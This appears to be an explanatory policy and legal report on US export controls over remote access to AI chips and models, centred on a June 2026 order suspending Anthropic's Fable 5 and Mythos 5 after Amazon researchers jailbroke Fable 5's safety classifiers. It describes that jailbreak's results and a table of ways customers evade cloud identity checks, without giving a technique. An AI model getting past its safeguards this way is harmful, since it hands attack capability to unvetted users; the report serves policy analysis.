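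Providers would also have had to report foreign customers' training runs if the resulting model might be useful for cyberattacks. Until the department set its own technical criteria, Biden's order defined such a model mainly as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. In the example above, the Shanghai company's run would have been too small to report, and the requirement would not have covered a Malaysian operator with no ties to an American provider.

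The proposal applied to "infrastructure as a service," meaning rented computers on which customers can run software they choose. Someone who uses a finished model through an API does not choose the software that runs on the computer. The proposal would therefore probably not have covered a foreign hacker who asked Claude to find software flaws, unless the hacker also rented a server.

The department took comments until April 29, 2024, but did not issue a final rule before Biden left office. On January 20, 2025, Trump revoked Biden's AI order, which was the basis for the training reports. He left his own 2021 order in place, so the department kept its mandate for identity checks. BIS has since made customer checks a condition of selling chips. Its January 2026 rule on chip exports to China (Federal Register, 2026) requires the recipient to screen its users to prevent unauthorized remote access.

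### What the Remote Access Security Act would change

The U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), in the version the House of Representatives passed, would let BIS regulate remote access directly. ECRA now covers exports, reexports and in-country transfers, and the bill would add "remote access" to that list throughout the statute, including the provisions on licenses and penalties. It would not itself require a license for anything. BIS would have to write regulations and tell two congressional committees what risk the regulations address, how they address it and how they may affect the economy, but the committees could not veto the regulations.

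The definition of remote access has four elements:

- A foreign person uses an item that is subject to US jurisdiction.
- The person does so through a network connection, such as the internet or a cloud service.
- The person is somewhere other than where the item is.
- The Secretary of Commerce has determined that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

None of these elements requires anything to cross a border. An Indian engineer in Seattle who uses a server in Virginia would meet the first three, provided the item is subject to US jurisdiction. An American citizen who uses the same server from Paris would not meet them, because the bill covers only foreign persons. By contrast, sending weights to Paris is an export whoever receives them.

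The bill applies to "items," which in export law means commodities, software and technology, and does not mention AI models. A chip is plainly an item, and a hosted model would be one too if BIS classified it as software or technology. The Secretary could then restrict API access to the model.

House members talked mainly about chips in the debate, which is printed in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The sponsor, Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, called remote access a major loophole that China could use. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, argued that a company barred from buying a technology should not be able to rent it. Gabe Amo, a Rhode Island Democrat, said the bill had become more urgent because the Trump administration had dropped the AI Diffusion Rule without replacing it. The argument for restricting rental is convincing where renting gives a customer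 much the same benefit as owning, as in a large training run, but it is weaker if the customer can get enough computing from Chinese chips or from suppliers beyond U.S. reach.

The chief objection is that the bill would give BIS broad discretion. The text the House passed lists no countries, so the Secretary could restrict users in Canada as well as in China, although Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican, told the House that it covered people from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The definition also includes access on a "negligent" basis, so a provider could face civil penalties for failing to notice who its customers were. The bill does not lower the standard for criminal liability. *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (Wise, 2026), a note from the law firm Crowell & Moring, warns of significant disruption for cloud companies, which have long built their compliance systems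 on the assumption that computing power is not an export.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 51 votes to 0, and the full House passed it on January 12, 2026. The House vote was 369 to 22, with 39 members not voting, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*, a page on a legislation-tracking site. The House had passed an earlier version in September 2024, but it lapsed when that Congress ended. Two Republican senators, David McCormick and Tom Cotton, and two Democratic senators, Ron Wyden and Chris Coons, backed a companion bill introduced in December 2025.

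Both bills went to the Senate Banking Committee. Another tracker, PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood*, still showed the House bill there in August 2026. On November 18, the law firm WilmerHale reported in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that the House bill had not become law. Unless both houses pass it before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

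### The November 2026 rule on foreign data centers

On November 16, 2026, BIS acted without the bill and released an interim final rule, a regulation that takes effect before the agency considers public comments. The rule restricts the sale of advanced chips to data centers abroad that rent computing to certain customers. It took effect on November 19. *Controls In The Cloud* (Holland & Knight, 2026) reports that the rule also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, including the 4E091 control on model weights.

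A supplier now needs a license if it knows that a foreign data center will provide more than a set amount of computing to a company based in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China, or to a company whose ultimate parent is based there. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes the rule as covering data centers located in embargoed countries, but the law firms that analyzed it agree that the location of the customer's headquarters matters and that the data center can be anywhere outside the United States.

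The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance," which BIS calculates by multiplying a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. The National Law Review estimates that 758 H100 chips would exceed it. For 16-bit operations, the threshold corresponds to 750,000 trillion operations per second:

12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000

At 40% of peak speed, a customer just below the threshold could perform about 9.5 × 10^24 training operations in a year. The customer would need four years to match the training compute of the largest Llama 3.1 model and more than ten to reach 10^26 operations. The rule is therefore a serious obstacle to training a frontier model in one data center, or in several that share their workloads.

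Running a trained model takes far less computing power than training one. A model with 500 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, fits on 16 H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory apiece. A Chinese company could therefore run about 47 copies of an open-weight model of that size on 757 rented chips and stay under the threshold.

The rule also applies when a data center's direct customer trains models for restricted companies or provides models to them, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). For example, if a Singapore firm rents chips in Malaysia and sells a Beijing bank access to a model running on them, the computing used for the bank counts. An operator that already provides this much computing to restricted companies must obtain a license within 90 days to continue.

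The rule does not cover data centers in the United States, because chips installed there have not been exported. This rule would not stop the Shanghai company from renting chips in Virginia, and it does not affect foreign customers of a model that an American developer runs on American servers. A data center in Malaysia is not exempt, even if an American company operates it.

BIS attached the license requirement to the hardware. If an operator starts serving restricted companies after the chips arrive, BIS treats the new use as an in-country transfer of the chips. In its 2009 opinion, BIS had already accepted limits on remote use as a condition of exporting particular computers, though it considered them unworkable for services spread across many machines. WilmerHale nonetheless doubts that BIS has statutory authority for every part of the new rule, because the rule also appears to regulate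 foreign operators' services. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that the rule considerably narrows the earlier position on cloud services but does not overturn it.

BIS also says a 2023 rule already required a license for chips when a restricted company would use more than half of a data center's computing power. That claim is hard to reconcile with the agency's statement in October 2023 that it was still considering how to respond to rented computing. If BIS is right, some suppliers broke the law for three years while believing they were complying.

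### What a cloud provider can know about a user

These controls depend on providers recognizing the people and companies they are meant to exclude. The table compares four common checks.

| Check | What the provider learns | How a user can get around it | What the provider sees after resale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing address | Where the payer claims to be, and often which country issued the card | A shell company or someone else's card | The reseller's address |
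| Network location | Where the connection appears to come from | A virtual private network or a rented server in another country | Often only the reseller's servers |
| Corporate owner | The parent company named in registers and customer documents | Nominee shareholders or holding companies in secretive jurisdictions | The reseller's owner, unless the reseller shares its customer records |
| Nationality | The citizenship or residence status shown on an identity document | A borrowed document or a shared account | Nothing, unless the reseller checks and reports each user |

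Even accurate information about a customer may not show whether a rule applies to them. A network address in Shanghai could belong to an American on a business trip, and one in Ohio to a Chinese citizen on a student visa. A company's ownership does not reveal its employees' nationalities, so a German manufacturer may pass every corporate check while an Iranian engineer on its staff uses the account. The engineer's nationality is irrelevant under a rule based on where companies are headquartered, but a rule that covers every foreign person applies to both the engineer and the German colleagues.

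Providers can also look at how much computing a customer uses. A customer who rents thousands of chips for months stands out and usually signs a negotiated contract, which gives the provider a chance to check them thoroughly and enough revenue to justify doing so. Someone who sends a few hundred requests to a model over an API looks like millions of other users. If its privacy terms allow it, the developer can read those requests and may learn what the person wants, but it can rarely identify the person from them.

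The November rule tries to address resale by making each company responsible for the next. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS expects chip suppliers to keep records of a foreign data center's customer checks, including checks on direct and indirect ownership. If the data center cannot or will not provide enough information, the supplier must resolve the problem before it ships. Data centers have a strong reason to cooperate because they need the chips, but their information may still be inaccurate. A supplier two contracts away has little chance of spotting a nominee owner that the data center missed.

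### Whether the bill implies that BIS lacks the power

Mayer Brown infers from the Remote Access Security Act that BIS needs additional authority to regulate remote access, because Congress would otherwise have no reason to consider granting it. WilmerHale adds that BIS advocated for the bill, apparently on the same understanding. The bill's wording gives the inference some support, since it lists remote access as a separate activity and adds it to the penalty provisions. A bill meant only to clarify the law could have stated that "export" includes remote access.

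Legislators often spell out an existing power to remove doubt about it, so the bill may not mean that current law excludes remote access. Amo told the House that current law does not "explicitly cover" remote access, which leaves open whether it does so implicitly. Lawler went further and said that physical export controls do not apply to it. Neither statement settles what Congress meant when it passed ECRA in 2018, and the Senate has not voted on the bill. The Supreme Court warned in *Pension Benefit Guaranty Corp. v. LTV Corp.* (1990) that a proposal that never became law is a particularly dangerous basis for interpreting an earlier statute.

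The advisory opinions are better evidence than the bill because in them BIS, which administers the rules, explained why it did not consider remote use of software an export. But BIS wrote all three before ECRA existed, and an agency may change its interpretation if the statute allows the new one and the agency explains the change.

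## The June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The June 12 order, which departed from the advisory opinions, was in force for 18 days. The dates of the letters and the shutdown are well documented, but the two sides disagree about the phone calls that preceded them, and most of what reporters know about those calls comes from unnamed sources. These sources all had interests to protect, since Anthropic wanted its models back on sale, Amazon had billions of dollars invested in Anthropic, and officials were defending an order they had just made.

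### The months before the release

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reconstructs the episode for Fortune from conversations with more than half a dozen people involved. It begins in April, when Anthropic announced the first Mythos model and withheld it from the public because it could find unknown software flaws and exploit them on its own. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to 12 American technology and financial firms, including Amazon, so they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. It then added about 40 US software companies in consultation with American security agencies.

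Foreign companies and governments wanted access too. The administration approved Anthropic's list of 111 trusted organizations, many of them overseas. According to a Washington Post report cited by Herrera and Nolan, Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Other outlets identified it as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China.

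Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the administration first threatened export controls over this incident, a couple of weeks before the June order. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that Anthropic cut off the telecom company without any such threat. The Washington Post reported that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 was released. If so, part of the government already wanted the controls before the jailbreak provided a reason to impose them.

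Anthropic was also in a dispute with the Pentagon. It had refused contract terms allowing any lawful use of its models because it wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The administration responded by telling federal agencies to stop using the models and designating the company a "supply chain risk," which Anthropic challenged in court.

On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary process for developers to show frontier models to the government before release. Multiple sources told Fox Business that officials had made clear to Anthropic that its next release would be the first test of the order (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

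### From the release to the order

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards, including safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and outputs and block those they classify as dangerous. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners for defensive work. A sufficiently broad jailbreak of Fable 5 would therefore have given anyone much of the capability that Anthropic had reserved for vetted defenders.

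Researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak within two days. By Herrera and Nolan's account, Amazon promptly notified Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call they had scheduled for another purpose. The officials encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because of the danger to banks. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day and stressed that he was worried about the cyber abilities of every lab's frontier models. This version comes from two sources familiar with Amazon.

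Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon called officials on Thursday night to share a written report, and that at least five other companies contacted officials that evening and on Friday morning. Reuters' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown*, which relies on one source, also describes Jassy as one of several technology leaders who raised concerns. Fox Business reports that the five other companies had themselves found a way around the safeguards. None of these outlets names the five companies, so it is hard to know whether they made independent findings or were only raising concerns about Amazon's.

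Politico published the most detailed account of the next 24 hours, and other outlets relayed it. According to Digital Today, Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles held an emergency meeting. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, came to the phone after about 75 minutes, and three more calls followed. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* lists Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, among the participants in the discussions. Amodei argued that the jailbreak was narrow, meaning it unlocked few of the blocked tasks. According to IAPP, citing Politico, officials felt that Amazon's findings were "proof" enough.

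An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday, June 12, trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving further details. On that timeline, the deadline passed at 2:30 p.m. with the models still online.

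Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Some later summaries, including the law firm Spencer Fane's note *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), treat the 90 minutes as the time Anthropic had to comply with the order. If Axios' source has the times right, the deadline fell almost three hours before the order and belonged to an earlier demand that was not backed by a license requirement.

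Bloomberg News saw the letter, and Business Standard carried Bloomberg's report. In the letter, Lutnick told Amodei that Anthropic had to apply for a license before sending either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located." Since the requirement covered destinations as well as people, it also applied to American citizens abroad. Lutnick warned of civil and criminal penalties, explained how to apply for a license and set no end date. He cited legal provisions but did not explain why he applied them to the two models. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg Law that the Commerce Department had sent the letter (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026).

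### The shutdown and the talks

By about 10 p.m. Anthropic had disabled both models for all users. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. In a statement that night, the company promised to comply and called the order a misunderstanding. It said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair process set by statute, and that this order did not meet that standard.

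Senior technical staff from Anthropic traveled to Washington over the weekend. The Commerce Department was due to meet three of them, Logan Graham, Dave Orr and Nicholas Carlini, on Monday, June 15, officials told Axios. Anthropic also had meetings planned with the CIA and with Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, about how it would follow the June 2 executive order.

Herrera and Nolan report that the talks had ended without an agreement by Tuesday. According to press accounts they cite, officials were insisting on safeguards for Fable 5 that nobody could bypass. Many specialists in AI security think no developer can currently build such safeguards. If that was the demand, Anthropic could not have met it, and a settlement depended on officials accepting less.

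On Thursday, June 18, Politico reported that Anthropic and the administration were working on a deal that would include a joint method for judging how dangerous future jailbreaks were. The same day, a bipartisan group of House members wrote to the administration to ask why it had imposed the restrictions and whether Anthropic's rivals should expect similar treatment (Duncan, 2026, *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions*).

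### The letters of June 26 and June 30

In his second letter, on Friday, June 26, Lutnick let some organizations use Mythos 5 again. He addressed this one to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, and wrote that the company's work with the government had "yielded significant progress" (Fortune, 2026). Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that Lutnick had determined that appropriate safeguards were in place for "certain trusted partners," listed in an annex to the letter. Anthropic no longer needed a license to provide Mythos 5 to these organizations or their foreign employees. Mayer Brown adds that the exemption also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff and that Lutnick did not mention exempting Fable 5.

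Reuters' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to some US companies* (2026) cites a source who said that more than 100 companies and institutions had access, including many in the Fortune 500. *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) describes them as cybersecurity firms. Anthropic, as quoted by Mayer Brown, described them more broadly as US organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

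An American company could need an exemption from the export control if it employed foreign nationals. For example, if an electricity company in Ohio had a Canadian engineer on its security team, she would have needed a license to use Mythos 5 under the June 12 order, though her American colleagues would not. Once the company was on the list, the exemption would have covered her too.

Mythos 5 thus came back before Fable 5, even though it had fewer safeguards. But the danger also depends on who uses a model. Anthropic knew which organizations were using Mythos 5, and the government had now accepted them by name, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department had evaluated "diversion risks," the chance that a controlled item ends up with someone other than its approved recipient.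 Those risks are easier to assess for a list of known companies. According to The State of AI, a news site, Lutnick kept the power to change the list at any time and to bring back licensing.

On Tuesday, June 30, Lutnick withdrew the license requirement for both models. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* says Reuters first reported the news, citing an unnamed source, and Anthropic confirmed it within hours. By then Anthropic had trained a new safety classifier to block the method Amazon had reported. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on July 1 through Anthropic's own products, and the company said its cloud partners would restore it as soon as they could. Bove (2026) called the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

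Not everyone who had Mythos 5 before got it back right away. In its June 30 post, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on extending access to its other Glasswing partners, American and foreign. The company no longer needed a license for any of them. It was presumably consulting officials because of the promises it had made and to avoid another order.

### The rival accounts

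David Sacks, co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology and formerly the administration's AI and crypto czar, gave the fullest version of the government's case under his own name. In a June 13 post on X, quoted in part in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he wrote that a partner trusted by both sides had found the jailbreak, and that Amodei had refused the administration's request to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks argued that Anthropic had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon and so could hardly dismiss a way of operating one as minor. He said he believed all this after talking to people inside and outside government, which suggests that he learned of Amodei's refusal secondhand.

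Most of the other claims come from unnamed people who spoke to Axios, Fox Business, Fortune or Politico.

| Point in dispute | Officials and people close to them | Anthropic and people close to it |
|---|---|---|
| Clearance before June 9 | Anthropic failed to "honor" the June 2 executive order | The government knew of the release and did not object, or gave explicit approval |
| Reaching Amodei | The company said he was at a wellness retreat | There was no retreat, and executives were in touch within 15 minutes |
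| The demand | Fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model | Take both models down within 90 minutes |
| The evidence | Amazon's findings were proof of a security threat | The first call gave no details, and by Friday night there was only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak |
| The response | Anthropic called it "not a real issue" and refused to act | Anthropic never refused to fix the problem |

Nobody disputes that Anthropic left the models online until the letter came, so Sacks is right that the company turned down one of the two options he describes. Whether it also refused to fix the jailbreak depends on what officials would have accepted as a fix. Anthropic announced its new classifier 18 days after the order, and it could not have trained and tested one in 90 minutes. It may have offered to repair the flaw while keeping the model up, which officials who wanted it down at once could have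 taken as a refusal. One source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that there would have been no order if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem *or* paused access. If that is accurate, a credible promise of a repair might have been enough.

Some of the smaller contradictions are also less serious than they first appear. The company's executives could have been in touch within 15 minutes even if Amodei took more than an hour to come to the phone. Anthropic's remark about "verbal evidence" refers to what the government gave it, but the company knew more than that. The same statement mentions a demonstration of the technique and a report that the company believed was behind the order, and Herrera and Nolan say Amazon had already told Anthropic about the finding. Anthropic was still guessing which finding had persuaded officials, because they had not put their reasons in writing.

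The claim of prior approval is harder to assess. In its June 12 statement, Anthropic said that the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had helped test the safeguards before release. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* also reports that both governments reviewed the model. A source close to the company first told Axios that the government had not objected to the release, and two days later Axios reported that Anthropic claimed explicit approval. Not objecting is different from approving, and under a voluntary process silence may mean only that officials had not finished their review. Even explicit approval would not have obliged officials to ignore a jailbreak found later.

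Kessler answered questions about the order at a public House hearing on July 14 (Swift, 2026, *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*). When Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, asked about Jassy's role, Kessler would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns (S&P Global, 2026). He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and that the government had evaluated the risk of the model spreading. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said such assessments were the job of CAISI, the Commerce Department body that tests AI models. He confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order and said no such review was required.

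That testimony does not establish when CAISI made its assessment. Officials learned of Amazon's findings on Thursday and Lutnick signed the letter on Friday, so CAISI either made its assessment within a day or relied on tests from before the release. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers have since tested both the old and the new safeguards and consider them extraordinarily strong. This is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's view, which would be odd coming from the body whose judgment supposedly justified the order, though strong safeguards can still fail against one particular method.

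Some people suspected another motive. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, wrote that he could not tell whether the order was a legal attack on Anthropic or extreme hawkishness about national security. Sacks and a White House official who spoke to Axios both denied any link to the Pentagon dispute. The quick withdrawal fits Sacks' claim that the administration wanted the models back once Anthropic had dealt with the jailbreak. But a source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios during the talks that the answer might be "an attitude fix," and Spencer Fane reads the decision to address the June 30 letter to Brown rather than Amodei as a sign that the two sides had negotiated around a personal quarrel. Officials may have been both worried about the jailbreak and impatient with Anthropic.

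### Whether a China-linked group was involved

Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cited one unnamed person in reporting for Semafor that the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. He wrote that it was unclear which organization was involved, how it had gained access and how the White House had learned of it.

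The story changed as others repeated it. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, wrote that Semafor had reported that the group used the jailbreak Amazon discovered, and Financial Express repeated that version. Semafor's article, as updated on June 13, refers only to access to Mythos. The difference matters because a group that already had access to Mythos would not need to jailbreak Fable 5, and a better classifier on Fable 5 would not keep it out.

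Anthropic told Semafor that the White House had not raised Chinese access when they discussed the jailbreak, and that the company prohibits use of its products from within China. These statements don't rule out Chinese access, because officials may have kept their suspicion to themselves and a user in China can hide their location by going through a server or company in another country. The suspicion may also have grown out of the earlier dispute over the South Korean telecom company, which the White House described to Axios as having direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party. None of these reports makes that connection, and the government has not published evidence of either the access or the telecom company's ties to the party.

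### Amazon's position

Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023. It supplied much of Anthropic's computing power and resold Claude to its cloud customers. It also trained and sold its own language models, took part in Project Glasswing, and provided cloud services to government agencies.

These relationships put Amazon in a good position to find a flaw and be believed. It had skilled security researchers, a reason to test any model it planned to offer customers, and experience of what Mythos could do without Fable 5's safeguards. It was also at risk, since hackers with such a model would probably attack companies that keep their data on Amazon's servers. Officials had dealt with Amazon for years, and they had some reason to think it would not raise a false alarm, because a shutdown would hurt both its investment and its sales of Claude.

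Amazon's other interests, by contrast, gave it reasons to speak up. It sells competing models, so it benefits when a rival's best one disappears. As a government supplier, it gains from appearing helpful and may find it awkward to refuse when officials ask for its opinion. As a reseller, it might also want a record of having warned someone in case a customer later misuses the product. Because these interests conflict with the earlier ones, we can't infer from them why Jassy spoke up. His reported remark that all frontier models worried him is weak evidence against the theory that he was targeting a rival, although it came from sources familiar with Amazon.

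It is also unclear who started the process. Nolan wrote that Amazon might have tested Fable 5 at the White House's request or on its own initiative. A source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it does not discuss the details, which suggests there was a request but does not confirm it. In Herrera and Nolan's later reconstruction, the subject came up almost by accident on a call about something else. These accounts can all be true if Amazon began testing for its own reasons and officials asked for its views once they heard of the result. But if officials had commissioned the tests, Jassy would have been answering a question from a government that was already considering export controls.

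It is equally uncertain what, if anything, Amazon asked officials to do when it shared the report. None of these accounts quotes Amazon as requesting a shutdown or an export control. Herrera and Nolan could not establish whether Jassy expected one, though they think he almost certainly knew about the tension between Anthropic and the administration. Amazon later stepped back from the negotiations. One Amazon engineer told Herrera and Nolan that colleagues were joking that the company had "snitched."

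### How security researchers usually report flaws

Security researchers customarily handle such findings through coordinated disclosure. They report the flaw privately to the vendor, give it time to issue a fix, and then publish the details. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, generally allows 90 days. The delay keeps attackers from learning about the flaw before users can protect themselves.

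If Herrera and Nolan are right, Amazon told Anthropic first. It also followed the custom of not publishing the method, which protects users from attackers. But the government heard about the finding unusually soon, and its response was also unusual. Fable 5 had been public for two days when Jassy spoke to Bessent, which left Anthropic little time to reproduce the finding, let alone fix the flaw. A government agency that learns of a flaw in ordinary software typically warns users or presses the vendor to fix it, and rarely forces the product off the market.

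Some features of frontier models favor bringing in the government earlier than with ordinary software. The developer loses revenue if it withdraws the model, so it is a poor sole judge of how serious a jailbreak is. If the jailbreak unlocks dangerous abilities, the people at risk are mostly third parties whose systems an attacker could reach, and they can't protect themselves by updating the model. The developer also needs less time to make a fix, because it can change a hosted model for everyone at once, while a maker of ordinary software has to wait for customers to install an update.

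When a company reports a finding early, officials may have to judge it before anyone has checked it, relying on a company that has its own interests. Anthropic gave Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, who told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with its contents. Anthropic chose her, so she was not a neutral reviewer, but nobody had appointed a neutral one. Nolan also quotes a warning from Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a policy research group, that the order could discourage laboratories from being open with the government about their models. Developers might likewise give their partners less access for testing.

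Anthropic has since opened a program on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible jailbreaks of Fable 5. It is also setting up a team to monitor the main channels for such reports around the clock. These steps should get the next finding to the right people at Anthropic faster, but they do not require a partner to wait before calling the Treasury.

### What Anthropic agreed to

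Two documents describe the terms on which the Commerce Department lifted the order. Lutnick's letter of June 30, quoted in Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, lists three commitments in general terms. Anthropic's post of the same day describes four in more detail.

| Subject | Lutnick's letter | Anthropic's post |
|---|---|---|
| Security risks | Detect and address risks in the models proactively | Investigate significant jailbreaks and misuse quickly, and share new safeguards so that the government can test them |
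| New releases | Work with the government on protocols, standards and releases for Mythos, Fable and future models | Give the government early access to models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic staff helping the testers |
| Reporting | Inform the government of any malicious activity | Notify officials of significant jailbreaks and misuse patterns, share threat reports before publication, and join a federal clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities |
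| Joint research | None named | Set up dedicated teams and provide computing power and testing expertise |
| Industry standards | Included in the work on protocols and standards | Help develop a shared, voluntary standard for all frontier developers |

The two versions differ most on reporting. Lutnick wrote of "any malicious activity," while Anthropic promised to report significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse. Read literally, Lutnick's phrase would cover every clumsy attempt to write a phishing email on a service with hundreds of millions of users. Anthropic's version is more workable, but it lets the company decide what counts as significant, and a disagreement over significance led to the order.

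How much the government gained is unclear. Anthropic acknowledged that its list combined new proposals with existing work, and it had already been cooperating with federal agencies on pre-release testing for nearly two years. Early access gives officials a chance to find problems sooner, but neither document gives them a formal veto over a release. The specific terms of the commitments in Lutnick's letter have not been disclosed, as Spencer Fane points out, so outsiders can't check whether Anthropic is keeping them.

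Lutnick also reserved the right to bring back the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to meet its commitments, according to DW. Spencer Fane notes that he set no criteria for that decision and promised no advance notice, hearing or appeal. The commitments bind only Anthropic, and the customers who lost access in June have no right to a warning if that happens again. Anthropic also cannot know beforehand which jailbreak would be serious enough to bring the order back. It announced that it was working with Microsoft, Google and Amazon to draft a common scale for judging jailbreaks.

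## How serious the reported jailbreak was and how severity is judged

Officials treated Amazon's finding as a threat to national security, and Anthropic called it narrow. They were partly judging different things. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. By that standard, any jailbreak of a Mythos-class model is alarming because of what the model can do. Anthropic looked at what this jailbreak had given its users and whether they could have got it elsewhere.

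### What Amazon's researchers found

According to Anthropic, the researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon has not published the report, but Anthropic gave a copy to the security specialist Katie Moussouris, who has written the fullest outside assessment of it. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the vulnerabilities were either publicly known or planted by the researchers, and that Fable 5 was doing ordinary defensive work. She believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report. Willison (2026) quotes an Atlantic article in which she says Anthropic is not paying her.

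A test on known or planted flaws can show that a safeguard failed, but not whether the model, prompted the same way, would find unknown flaws in well-maintained software. Anthropic withheld the first Mythos model because it could find such flaws. Moussouris' description supports Anthropic's claim that the researchers obtained little of value to an attacker, but it doesn't show how much more they could have obtained from harder material.

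Commentators also disagree about whether the output counts as defensive. Kahn (2026) points out in Fortune that an attacker could use the same process to find flaws. Moussouris accepts that but argues that defenders need this help every day and that any capable model can give it.

### Anthropic's re-test

After the order, Anthropic ran other models on the same material. It reports that many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It also names eight models that it says could all reproduce the single demonstration of an exploit: Kimi K2.7, two OpenAI models (GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5) and five Claude models ranging from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.8.

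Kimi K2.7 matters most of these for the export control. Anthropic and OpenAI can block requests to their own models, but anyone who has downloaded Kimi K2.7 can run it without a developer monitoring its use. If it does the same work, keeping Fable 5 from foreigners would not have denied them this ability.

Anthropic ran this test on its own product while trying to get it back on sale. It does not say how many attempts each model made, how often each succeeded or how much help each needed. A model that succeeds once in 20 tries can "produce the same demonstration" as one that succeeds every time, but it is less useful to an attacker. The comparison also covers only what Amazon's researchers obtained. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos, but it does not describe any attempt to obtain more with the technique.

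Some outside experts supported Anthropic's conclusion on more general grounds. Kahn reports that about 100 cybersecurity professionals signed an open letter organized by Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook. They wrote that Mythos-class models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good," and that several other models could review code similarly. According to Moussouris, her fellow signatories had not read Amazon's report when they signed, so the letter is evidence about AI models in general rather than this finding. The letter also goes further than Anthropic, which says Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model.

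Neither Amazon nor CAISI has published an account that would confirm or contradict the re-test, although Anthropic says it reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government. On June 26, *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a commentary from the think tank Center for a New American Security, still described the severity as contested. In *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*, Techzine agreed with Anthropic that the jailbreak was minor at most, but admitted knowing very little about the specifics.

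The available evidence therefore favors Anthropic's account of what the researchers obtained. There is much less evidence about what someone who kept trying might have obtained with the technique.

### How Fable 5's safeguards sort requests

Amazon's finding was a jailbreak only because Fable 5 was supposed to refuse the work. In a second post about the model's return, published in early July, Anthropic explained which requests its safety classifiers are meant to block. The classifiers sort cybersecurity requests into four categories.

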